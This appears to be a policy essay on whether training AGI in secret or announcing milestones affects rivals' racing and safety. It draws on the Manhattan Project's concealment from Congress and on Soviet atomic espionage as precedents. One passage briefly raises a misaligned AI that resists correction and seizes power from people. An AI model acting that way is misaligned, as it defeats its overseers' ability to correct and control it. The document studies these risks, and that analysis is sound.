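# Secret Development of AGI and the Effect of Announcing Milestones on Rivals

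## What is kept secret, and from whom

In a long-running debate about AI, some argue that announcing a milestone makes a developer's rivals work faster and take less care. Others argue that rivals race as hard as they can anyway, so secrecy slows nobody down and leaves fewer people to notice mistakes.

The argument matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. A state or company close to building one would have to decide whom to tell, and researchers disagree about whether secrecy would be safer or more dangerous. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders kept it secret from most of Congress, but Stalin knew about it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used to think secrecy would be safer but came to think it more dangerous, and he explains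 why in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

### AGI, milestones, races and leads

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions still differ. Kokotajlo's requires a system that matches the best human at every job. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires much the same, plus the ability to pursue complex goals independently over long periods. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests cover ten areas of cognition, including reasoning and memory, and GPT-4 scored 27% on them and GPT-5 57%. A laboratory that had promised to announce AGI could therefore stay silent about a model and keep its promise under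 one definition but break it under another.

A milestone is a step in capability large enough that learning of it would change what rivals, governments or the public believe about how near AGI is. This includes surprising results that a laboratory keeps secret, but excludes record scores that everyone expected.

A race is a competition in which each side gives up some safety for speed because it fears that the other will finish first. Two companies that hurry to launch products but keep their safety testing intact are competing but not racing in this sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better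 if neither raced than if both did.

Taken literally, that game supports the view that announcements change little, since racing is already the best reply to anything a rival does or reveals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the game does not fit AGI, because racing is in nobody's interest once each side accounts for the catastrophes that racing makes more likely. They also doubted that a race to AGI had begun when they wrote.

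A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why a lead matters for safety. If designing and testing a way to control an AI takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system functions, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay in front. With a two-month lead, it has to choose between doing the work and keeping its lead, and a less careful rival may overtake it.

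Outsiders find it hard to measure a laboratory's lead, partly because laboratories do not show their best systems. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it exists. The gap has not closed. An Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), cites sources who describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the released ones. A rival that compares itself with the released models will overestimate how close it is to the frontier.

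### What a developer can hide

Bostrom describes openness as a vector, a quantity with several dimensions that each admit of degrees. Secrecy divides up in the same way, and for the question of rivals four objects matter:

- the existence of the project;
- what its systems can do (telling others this is *capability disclosure*);
- how the developer made them, meaning the algorithms, data, training recipes or code (telling others this is *method disclosure*);
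- the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and which let whoever holds them run it.

A developer can reveal one of these and keep the rest secret. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The company published the proof, said that the model was "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model on sale, and described how some 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem at once. It did not explain how it had trained the model, and it did not release it. OpenAI said it made the announcement because the world should know about the pace of progress.

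Each object is worth something different to a rival. A rival that learns a project exists learns that someone thinks the goal is worth the money. If it learns of a capability, it also knows that the goal is reachable, which may help persuade a board or a finance ministry, but it must still do the research. Knowing the methods saves it that research. Bostrom points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, which narrows the gaps between them. Having the weights saves the rival nearly all the work, because a thief with enough computers to run them catches up on the day of the theft. The worry about announcements is therefore that they may motivate a rival, whereas leaked methods or weights would make it more able to compete. An argument for guarding methods and weights does not by itself justify silence about a project's existence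 or capabilities.

### Whom a developer can keep in the dark

Besides rivals, the audiences for disclosure are government overseers, outside scientists, and the public. Bostrom expected some developers to aim disclosures at the audiences they thought most constructive. Technocrats might prefer to inform scientific and political elites, fearing that a wide debate would produce more argument than understanding. Believers in direct democracy would object that the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, executives, and officials.

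Under a US order, the government asks companies to show it powerful new models before they release them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House finished the framework for this testing in August 2026 but had still not made it public on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

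Outside scientists can also learn things that the public does not. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems automating research. It later updated its review to anticipate changes that had not yet appeared in the public version of the report.

A project can stay secret from the public after a competitor has learned of it. Suppose a laboratory called Alder trains a system that does the work of its best engineers. It informs the head of government and gives four university scientists supervised access, but does not tell the legislature or the public. A competitor notices that Alder has stopped hiring programmers and doubled its order for chips, and a former Alder employee tells it the rest over dinner. The competitor now knows that the project exists and roughly what the system can do, though it does not have the methods or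 the weights. Alder meant to hide the project from its competitor, but legislators and voters are the ones who still do not know about it.

### Four harms

"Safer" and "riskier" can refer to four different harms, and the same secret can reduce one while it increases another.

The first is loss of control. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, might resist correction and take power from people. Secrecy could lower this risk by preserving a lead that the developer then spends on safety. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, considers that companies caught in an unsustainable race might slow it by no longer releasing their most advanced systems, or information about them. Secrecy could also raise the risk by leaving the judgement to a few insiders. Bostrom argues that developers fool themselves more easily about safety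 than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on it, so safety work gains more from outside scrutiny. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve future models for use inside the company, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The second risk is concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting control over others through exclusive access to advanced AI. Secrecy raises this risk fairly directly, since people cannot resist or share in what they do not know about. Secrecy might lower the risk if it shuts out a group that would have abused the technology. That defence depends on the character of the people inside the project, which outsiders cannot easily check.

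Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if a government believes AGI would let a rival dominate it, it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. Secrecy lowers this danger when other governments see nothing to alarm them, but raises it when they have to guess at a rival's progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when governments act on rumour, the mere perception that a rival is months from a breakthrough can destabilise relations between states. It adds that AGI projects run inside commercial data centres, where activity is much harder for other states to verify than at nuclear sites.

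The last harm is misuse after theft or leakage, for instance by terrorists or criminals who obtain the weights. Secrecy about weights and methods lowers this risk, and few writers on either side dispute that. Secrecy about capabilities can raise it, since people who do not know that an AI can break into their software have no reason to repair it. Theft can also set off the previous harm. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, lists the theft of systems or algorithmic secrets among the most likely triggers of open war late in a race. It also favours rules requiring companies to be transparent, even if only to government officials.

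### From a disclosure to a rival's decision

The claim that announcements make the world less safe by spurring rivals depends on four steps: a rival hears of a disclosure, learns something new from it, changes its effort, and then changes how much care it takes over safety.

Disclosing a milestone does not always lead rivals to speed up and cut back on testing. A confidential report to the makers of faulty software may never reach a competitor. A press release teaches nothing to a state whose spies reported the same facts a year earlier. A rival that already uses every chip and engineer it can get cannot add more effort, and one that decides it has lost may give up. A rival that does speed up might buy more computers and leave its testing alone. It is most likely to cut testing when officials fear defeat above everything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns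 that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, formally models most of the chain. A laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can act and the chance of an accident falls. A competitor that reads the warning concludes that the hazard is real, which makes rushing riskier. It also infers that the laboratory is probably advanced, since advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, and this makes catching up more valuable. The competitor accelerates only if the second effect outweighs the first. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from being chased, so they stay silent more often. A rational competitor therefore infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one.

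Ding's numerical illustration, which uses assumed inputs rather than estimates, shows that the size of the laboratory's reward for reporting can determine whether warnings raise or lower the chance of an accident. With a moderate reward, the competitor accelerates after about 61% of warnings, but warnings still lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. With a larger reward, the competitor accelerates after every warning, and warnings raise the chance by 0.077 percentage points. If the laboratory in the first case can also report confidentially to defenders, the competitor accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk grows more than sixfold. When the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings always reduce the overall risk, because the laboratory would not otherwise issue a warning that could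 make its competitor accelerate.

Two of the model's assumptions matter to the larger dispute. The competitor starts at a planned pace and is free to exceed it, so the model cannot test the view that rivals are already at full speed. Acceleration also raises the risk of an accident by definition, so the model cannot test the last link either. The direction of the third link also depends on the size of the lead. Ding notes that news of progress would discourage a competitor that thought the lead insurmountable.

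Real cases are harder to interpret. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. By its own account, the rumours and its new model's recent performance led it to try all the open problems. Its agents solved Navier–Stokes four days later. The rumours reached OpenAI without any announcement and helped prompt its effort even though they were partly wrong. The two mathematicians behind them, one of them an Anthropic employee, had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

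The third link is in dispute. OpenAI says that a rumour started its work on the problem. Tristan Buckmaster, the other mathematician, said in Scientific American that OpenAI apparently had a team on the problem already, and that the rumour turned its attention to a neglected version of the question. On the fourth link, OpenAI says that it kept the same monitoring and isolation that it uses in all its frontier evaluations.

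## 1939 to 1945: A bomb project hidden from Congress

Physicists tried to keep the atomic bomb secret three years before the US Army took charge of building it. In January 1939 they learned that Otto Hahn, a chemist in Germany, had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, saw that this might lead to a bomb. He had worked out in 1933 that if each split atom released neutrons that split more atoms, the reaction could sustain itself and power a bomb, and he had transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep the idea secret.

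Szilard now wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the two physicists he thought most likely to have the same idea, to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another. Fermi and Szilard both believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unproven possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

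In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi met Edward Teller in New York to decide whether to publish. Szilard and Teller were against it, and Fermi accepted the majority's view. But Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April, and the April paper showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office began immediately afterwards. Ord connects such cases to the "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can act alone, so whoever is most optimistic about the action decides for everyone.

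The dates suggest, but do not prove, that the French papers helped start the German project. Withholding the papers would probably not have delayed the Germans for long, since many people had the idea soon after learning about fission.

### What the withheld papers kept from Germany

American scientists at first rejected voluntary censorship. Many changed their minds when war broke out, and in April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to withhold papers on uranium fission, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history. By then Szilard was also pressing colleagues one at a time. He stopped Fermi from publishing evidence that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep a reactor going, and he stopped the physicist Louis Turner from publishing the idea of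 a plutonium bomb.

Withholding Turner's paper kept little from Germany, whose scientists worked out the plutonium route themselves in July 1940. Graphite is a better case for secrecy. British and German physicists both measured it wrongly and gave up on it. The Americans told the British about their mistake, but the Germans never discovered theirs and relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

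Even here, Fermi's silence only partly explains why the Germans misjudged graphite. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of it in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently overlooked it. A paper by Fermi might have been harder to miss. The episode supports secrecy about methods more than secrecy about what is possible, because Germany already knew in 1939 that a chain reaction might work.

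### Paying for the bomb

According to the historian Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, President Roosevelt authorised the Army's project in March 1942 and demanded "absolute secrecy". Late that year Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science agency, told Roosevelt that developing a bomb would cost $400 million. In a letter quoted in Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Bush warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He advised the president to ask Congress for money he could spend at his own discretion.

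At first the War Department paid for the project out of money Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, and they decided they had to tell some members of Congress what the money was for. Roosevelt told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to join Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, in briefing the leaders of both parties.

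On 18 February 1944 the three men went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. Stimson described the project's history and cost. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall explained how it might help win the war. The House leaders promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Stimson and Bush gave four senators the same briefing in June, with the War Department's budget officer standing in for Marshall.

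Congress voted about $800 million for the project that year, under the phrase "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says she read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned that part of the bill. She also learned that the organisers invited one senator to the June briefing by telephone, an hour beforehand, and told him not to tell even his own staff where he was going. Another senator, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before that day.

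### How many legislators knew

Edmondson says "seven or eight" legislators were informed, and the introduction to her interview says eight. The National Counterintelligence Center names seven people at the two briefings, and Edmondson does not identify an eighth, so seven is the better figure for 1944. More legislators learned something in 1945, though most learned much less.

| When | Who | What they learned |
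|---|---|---|
| February 1944 | Representatives Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin | The project's history, cost, expected destructive power and military use |
| June 1944 | Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges | The same |
| By February 1945 | Members of two House appropriations subcommittees | That a very secret and expensive project existed, and roughly why the Army needed the money |
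| May 1945 | Representatives Clarence Cannon, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder, Albert Engel and John Taber | What they saw on a two-day tour of the Tennessee plants |

Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb project, but congressional leaders from both parties did, and they helped to keep it from their colleagues. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, disclosed after the war that congressional leaders had known of its importance, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. In Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, an interviewee gives a popular version of the story that omits most of these leaders, saying that only "one or two key senators" knew.

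The best evidence about the House subcommittees is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which Under Secretary Robert Patterson sent to Stimson on 25 February. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had testified off the record, in closed sessions, and that officials had mentioned the project to the subcommittee on military appropriations "in a general way". Two weeks before the memorandum, he had asked a second subcommittee to let the department move more money into "expediting production". He told its members that the project was vital to winning the war and had already cost $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several of their other questions, and they did not object.

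These members had therefore approved a huge sum after being told the project's name and importance, but not what the money would buy. Although they could have refused the money, they could not judge whether the project was worth its cost or dangerous.

### The inquiries that failed

About 120,000 people were working at the project's sites, many of them constituents of members of Congress. Patterson reported rumours of waste and expensive housing, and a "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could get no official information.

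Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. The committee decided to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused to allow it. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project there. The Office of Censorship got the story withdrawn before it spread widely. Truman spent years trying to audit the project, and Stimson told him the full story only after he became president.

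Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, got further. He was known for inspecting military sites at his own expense, and he grew suspicious when officials would not let him into the one in Tennessee. They talked him out of a visit in late 1943. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that, according to his information, scientists had sold the president on "breaking down the atom". He had also heard that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the project's funds and make the rumours public.

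Patterson met Engel the next day, along with Taber and another congressman. He told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that the country's ablest companies and scientists supported it. Engel replied that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for now. He also proposed sending a small group of discreet legislators to see the sites.

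In February, Engel agreed not to object on the floor of the House, and in return Stimson and Taber promised him a visit to some of the installations. Wellerstein writes that Stimson kept Engel out of the secret and that Engel eventually fell into line. That is true of February, but in May Engel joined the tour of Tennessee. Groves guided the visitors himself, and they went home ready to support his budget. Engel had forced the department to give ground by threatening its money, which he could do because he had heard the rumours.

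### Why the project's leaders kept Congress out

Bush feared leaks, with some reason. Wellerstein notes that Truman, who by then roughly understood the project's purpose, told a constituent about it. Edmondson recounts that Rayburn once caught one of the seven briefed members talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not.

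Congress was nevertheless a small part of the leak problem. Around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, so telling another dozen legislators would have added few people to the number who might let something slip. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports, from the project's declassified official history, that security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorised people. Most were careless talk. In one set of cases, clergymen in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in uranium 235, which they had read about in a Bible college pamphlet.

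Unlike a talkative welder, a legislator could cut off the project's money. Bush worried that an appropriations committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction, and Wellerstein thinks he was probably right. The congressional leaders who heard the case for the bomb in 1944 accepted it readily, but Marshall's reputation helped, and the government had already spent a great deal by then. A committee that heard the same case in 1942, from a scientist few of its members knew of, might have refused. It would also have been right to doubt Bush's cost estimate, since the project ended up costing about five times as much.

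Groves also valued the freedom secrecy gave him to make decisions with little regard for normal politics. The official history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" for this reason. He built full-size factories around three unproven processes without first testing them in pilot plants, which caused repeated shutdowns but saved time. Ord credits much of the American success to this willingness to try every route at once. The two very different types of bomb were ready within three days of each other.

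It is harder to say how much of that freedom came from secrecy. The country was at war, and the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war effort. Congress might have tolerated expensive gambles in 1943 even if it had known about them, but because of the secrecy Groves did not have to find out whether it would.

### Overseers and spies

Wellerstein makes a stronger claim about what the leaders feared, writing that Germany probably could not have stopped the project if it had learned of it, whereas Congress could have. This could mean that avoiding oversight at home mattered more to them than stopping spies.

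Their stated aims do not support that conclusion. They wanted to keep the Axis powers ignorant, to make Germany less likely to speed up its own work, and to use the bomb by surprise. They also spent heavily on security. Groves had eleven intelligence offices around the country, and his agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. Bodyguards followed the leading scientists almost everywhere.

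Groves also imposed what he called compartmentalisation, under which each person learned only what their job required. Most workers did not know what their own plant was making. Groves applied the rule to members of Congress too, since he held that rank or office alone did not entitle anyone to information.

Some scientists thought the rule slowed the work it was protecting. Szilard told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if people working on different parts of the problem had been free to talk. This is one critic's estimate and can't be checked, but if he was even partly right, secrecy reduced the lead it was meant to protect. Edward Condon, another physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory after a month, largely because of the restrictions. James Franck conceded that the officers had to be strict, but said the country had paid a "stiff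 price" in talent and time. Groves believed the rule made people more efficient by keeping their minds on their own tasks.

The leaders cared most about speed and relaxed the security rules when speed required it. Groves made Oppenheimer head of Los Alamos knowing about his past links with communist organisations. When an army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party, Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared anyway and called him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. Stimson likewise disclosed the project to congressional leaders when he needed their votes, and to Engel's group when Engel threatened the budget.

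The leaders treated both overseers and spies as threats to the timetable, and they took risks with either to stay on schedule. The evidence does not show that they considered escaping oversight more important than stopping spies. But they were more successful at keeping Congress out. Soviet spies at Los Alamos obtained far more technical detail than Stimson gave any legislator.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

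In the summer of 1942 a group led by Oppenheimer and Teller was studying a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller noticed that either a fission bomb or a hydrogen bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth. That heat might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, and the reaction from a single test might then spread around the world and kill everyone.

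Not everyone in the group took the idea seriously, but Oppenheimer did, and he reported it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. The scientists immediately did more calculations, which convinced all of them, including Teller, that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because of Teller's very pessimistic assumptions.

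Ord credits the group for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but criticises how it checked. Wartime secrecy ruled out the external review that an ordinary academic paper gets. The people who did the calculation also wanted the bomb for their country, which could have made them too ready to accept a reassuring answer. This resembles Bostrom's worry that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability. The bomb's makers would have learned at once if it failed to explode, but nobody would have survived to learn from a mistake about igniting the atmosphere.

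Very few people were in a position to object. Compton and the physicists in the group could have, but they were all working to build the bomb. Stimson did not brief any legislators until about a year and a half later, so none of them could have objected. The National Counterintelligence Center mentions only cost, science, destructive power and strategy among the subjects he and his colleagues covered when they did brief them.

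The 1942 calculation was correct, but that does not show that the secrecy was harmless. Ord argues that, with everyone's lives at stake, the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and he doubts that it was. He cites the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the form they were relying on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. The scientists had spent longer on that calculation than on the one in 1942, and they knew more about fusion by then.

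The later mistake shows that good scientists working in secret could be confidently wrong about fusion. But we cannot infer from one case how likely the earlier mistake was, and misjudging the size of an explosion is a different kind of error from missing a reaction that never stops.

If Congress had been told about the project, Senator Thomas could have asked who else had checked Teller's equations, and whether a handful of scientists should decide what risk was acceptable for everyone on Earth. He had never heard of fission, so he could not have found an error in the equations himself.

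Ord suggests two remedies that the project could have used without telling outsiders. One team could have made the strongest case against going ahead, and another could have worked through the problem independently to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. Groves employed enough physicists for both. The lack of a second opinion was therefore partly a choice, and secrecy meant that nobody outside the project could question it.

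German leaders faced a similar question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a fission reaction once it started. Heisenberg gave him no final answer, and Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. If Teller's fear had been justified, a German bomb would have been as deadly to Americans as one of their own, and the United States would have had good reason to warn its enemy. But a warning would also have revealed to Germany that American physicists were seriously working on a bomb, the same difficulty a laboratory faces in Ding's model.

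## 1941 to 1949: What Stalin knew and when the Soviet project sped up

Groves's security measures kept the bomb secret from Germany and from nearly all of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. About a year before Groves took charge of the American project, Soviet intelligence already had a British report that a bomb was feasible. Stalin knew a secret that his allies thought was safe, but he did little with it for almost four years. He gave the Soviet bomb project his government's full support only in August 1945.

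Soviet physicists had thought of a bomb without help from spies. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) urged the defence minister to organise work on the military use of atomic energy. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian describes how two other physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls and another refugee, Otto Frisch, built on the same paper when they secretly advised the British government that a bomb was practical. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

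Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and nuclear research there almost stopped.

### What Moscow knew and what it did

Below Stalin, the two most important men in the Soviet project were Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work.

| Date | What Moscow knew | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | British physicists think 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb | Nothing |
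| By April 1942 | Britain, the United States and Germany are all working on a bomb | Nothing until September, when Stalin orders a small research programme |
| 1943 | A reactor can run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb | Kurchatov starts work with about 50 people |
| 1944 | The effort abroad is enormous | Beria takes over the project at the end of the year |
| May 1945 | Implosion may be the way to set off plutonium | Kurchatov and Beria ask for about 400 more staff |
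| July 1945 | The Americans plan a test for around 10 July | Nothing that any surviving order confirms |
| August 1945 | The bomb works and can destroy a city | Stalin orders a crash programme |

The British report came from the MAUD committee, six physicists whom the government had asked to check Frisch and Peierls's argument. John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, leaked it. Ord dates Cairncross's summary to September 1941, and Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October. Beria took no action. The German army was then advancing on the city, and the report described a weapon that would take two or three years to make.

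Georgii Flerov, a physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, saw no stolen papers but still worked out that the West had a project. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, a result of the censorship that Szilard and his colleagues had organised, and concluded that someone was keeping the work secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The American physicists had revealed that they had a project by hiding their methods, and Ord doubts that they could have avoided this.

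Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, gives a later date. This fits better because American scientists only began withholding papers systematically in April 1940. Peierls was unsure whether Flerov's letter would have changed anything by itself. By then, Stalin also had the British report and intelligence about a German project.

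On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume research. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942) gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It ordered only laboratory-scale work, and that work ran late. By February 1943 the Academy had set up its laboratory but had only a draft design for one of the machines meant to separate uranium-235, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of the Secretariat of Council of the People's Commissars of USSR* (1943).

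Kurchatov did not want the job at first. He doubted the Soviet Union could finish a bomb in time to use it in the war, and he wanted to do something that would help win it. But when he read the stolen British report in late 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

Intelligence about reactors had a quicker effect. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator formed a uniform mixture. They had calculated, correctly, that such a reactor needed enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium. That news alone led Soviet physicists to reconsider, and they almost immediately found the better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced out inside the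 moderator. A bare report that a capability exists can therefore also save a skilled rival some of the research, if the rival has ruled out the right approach.

None of this brought Kurchatov the resources he wanted. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Kurchatov (1944) told Beria that other countries had assembled scientific and engineering power on a scale never seen before, and that the Soviet position was "completely unsatisfactory". The request for 400 more people, including support staff, came eight months later, after Germany's surrender. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had around 1,000 people, or fewer. The Manhattan Project had more than 100,000.

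### What the spies delivered

By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. The most valuable described implosion.

The simplest atomic bomb works like a gun, firing one piece of uranium-235 into another. It is easy to design, but separating enough uranium-235 from ordinary uranium takes a huge industry. Plutonium is easier to obtain, because a reactor makes it and chemists extract it. But reactor plutonium contains an impurity that starts the chain reaction too early for a gun to work. A plutonium bomb needs implosion instead, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Ord thinks the Americans probably could not have made implosion work in time without three particular experts.

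Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had volunteered to spy for the Soviets at 19, also described implosion. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that a second source was valuable because it made a hoax less likely, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed. Other spies sent plans of the Tennessee plant, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's trigger. Historians were still finding new spies seventy years later. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on one of them, Oscar Seborer, who according to an informant had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb".

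Most of them spied out of conviction. Hall told his contact that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. He later said that he had meant only to reveal that the project existed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* doubts this, since Hall had also said in 1944 that the Soviet Union should follow the progress of experiments and construction. Either way, he leaked the secret partly because one country might otherwise have had a monopoly on the bomb without others knowing.

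The Americans did not realise how much information they had lost. In 1944, officials wrote in the project's internal history that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and were hostile to each other.

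### Why Beria did not trust the reports

Beria thought the material from London might be disinformation. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a former intelligence officer who recalled that Beria had suspected from the beginning that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. According to The Independent, Beria told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

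His suspicion that the intelligence was forged was reasonable. Fake reports of an atomic project would have been an easy way to make a poor country waste its scientists' time, and nobody built a reactor until December 1942. Although Kurchatov could check the physics on paper, he had no way to confirm from Moscow that the Americans were building factories the size of towns.

Beria also limited who could help with the checking. Kurchatov was one of very few scientists allowed to read the reports, and he could not tell most of his colleagues that they existed. He passed on what he learned as suggestions in meetings and seminars, and gained a great reputation for intuition. His colleagues then did the experiments and calculations themselves. Moscow was well informed, but because of American secrecy it had no public evidence to settle whether the information was true.

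### How much time the stolen papers saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets vary a good deal, and so does the reasoning behind them.

Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that intelligence saved it two to three years. He based this on the strength of Soviet physics and chemistry and on the progress Zeldovich and Khariton had made by 1941. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls the figure a subjective guess, though one by the scholar who has studied the Soviet programme most closely. It gets some support from the history of Soviet uranium enrichment. The plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and Holloway says that if they had produced it sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have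 been the simple gun type. Even a team that had failed to invent implosion could therefore have had a gun-type bomb around 1951.

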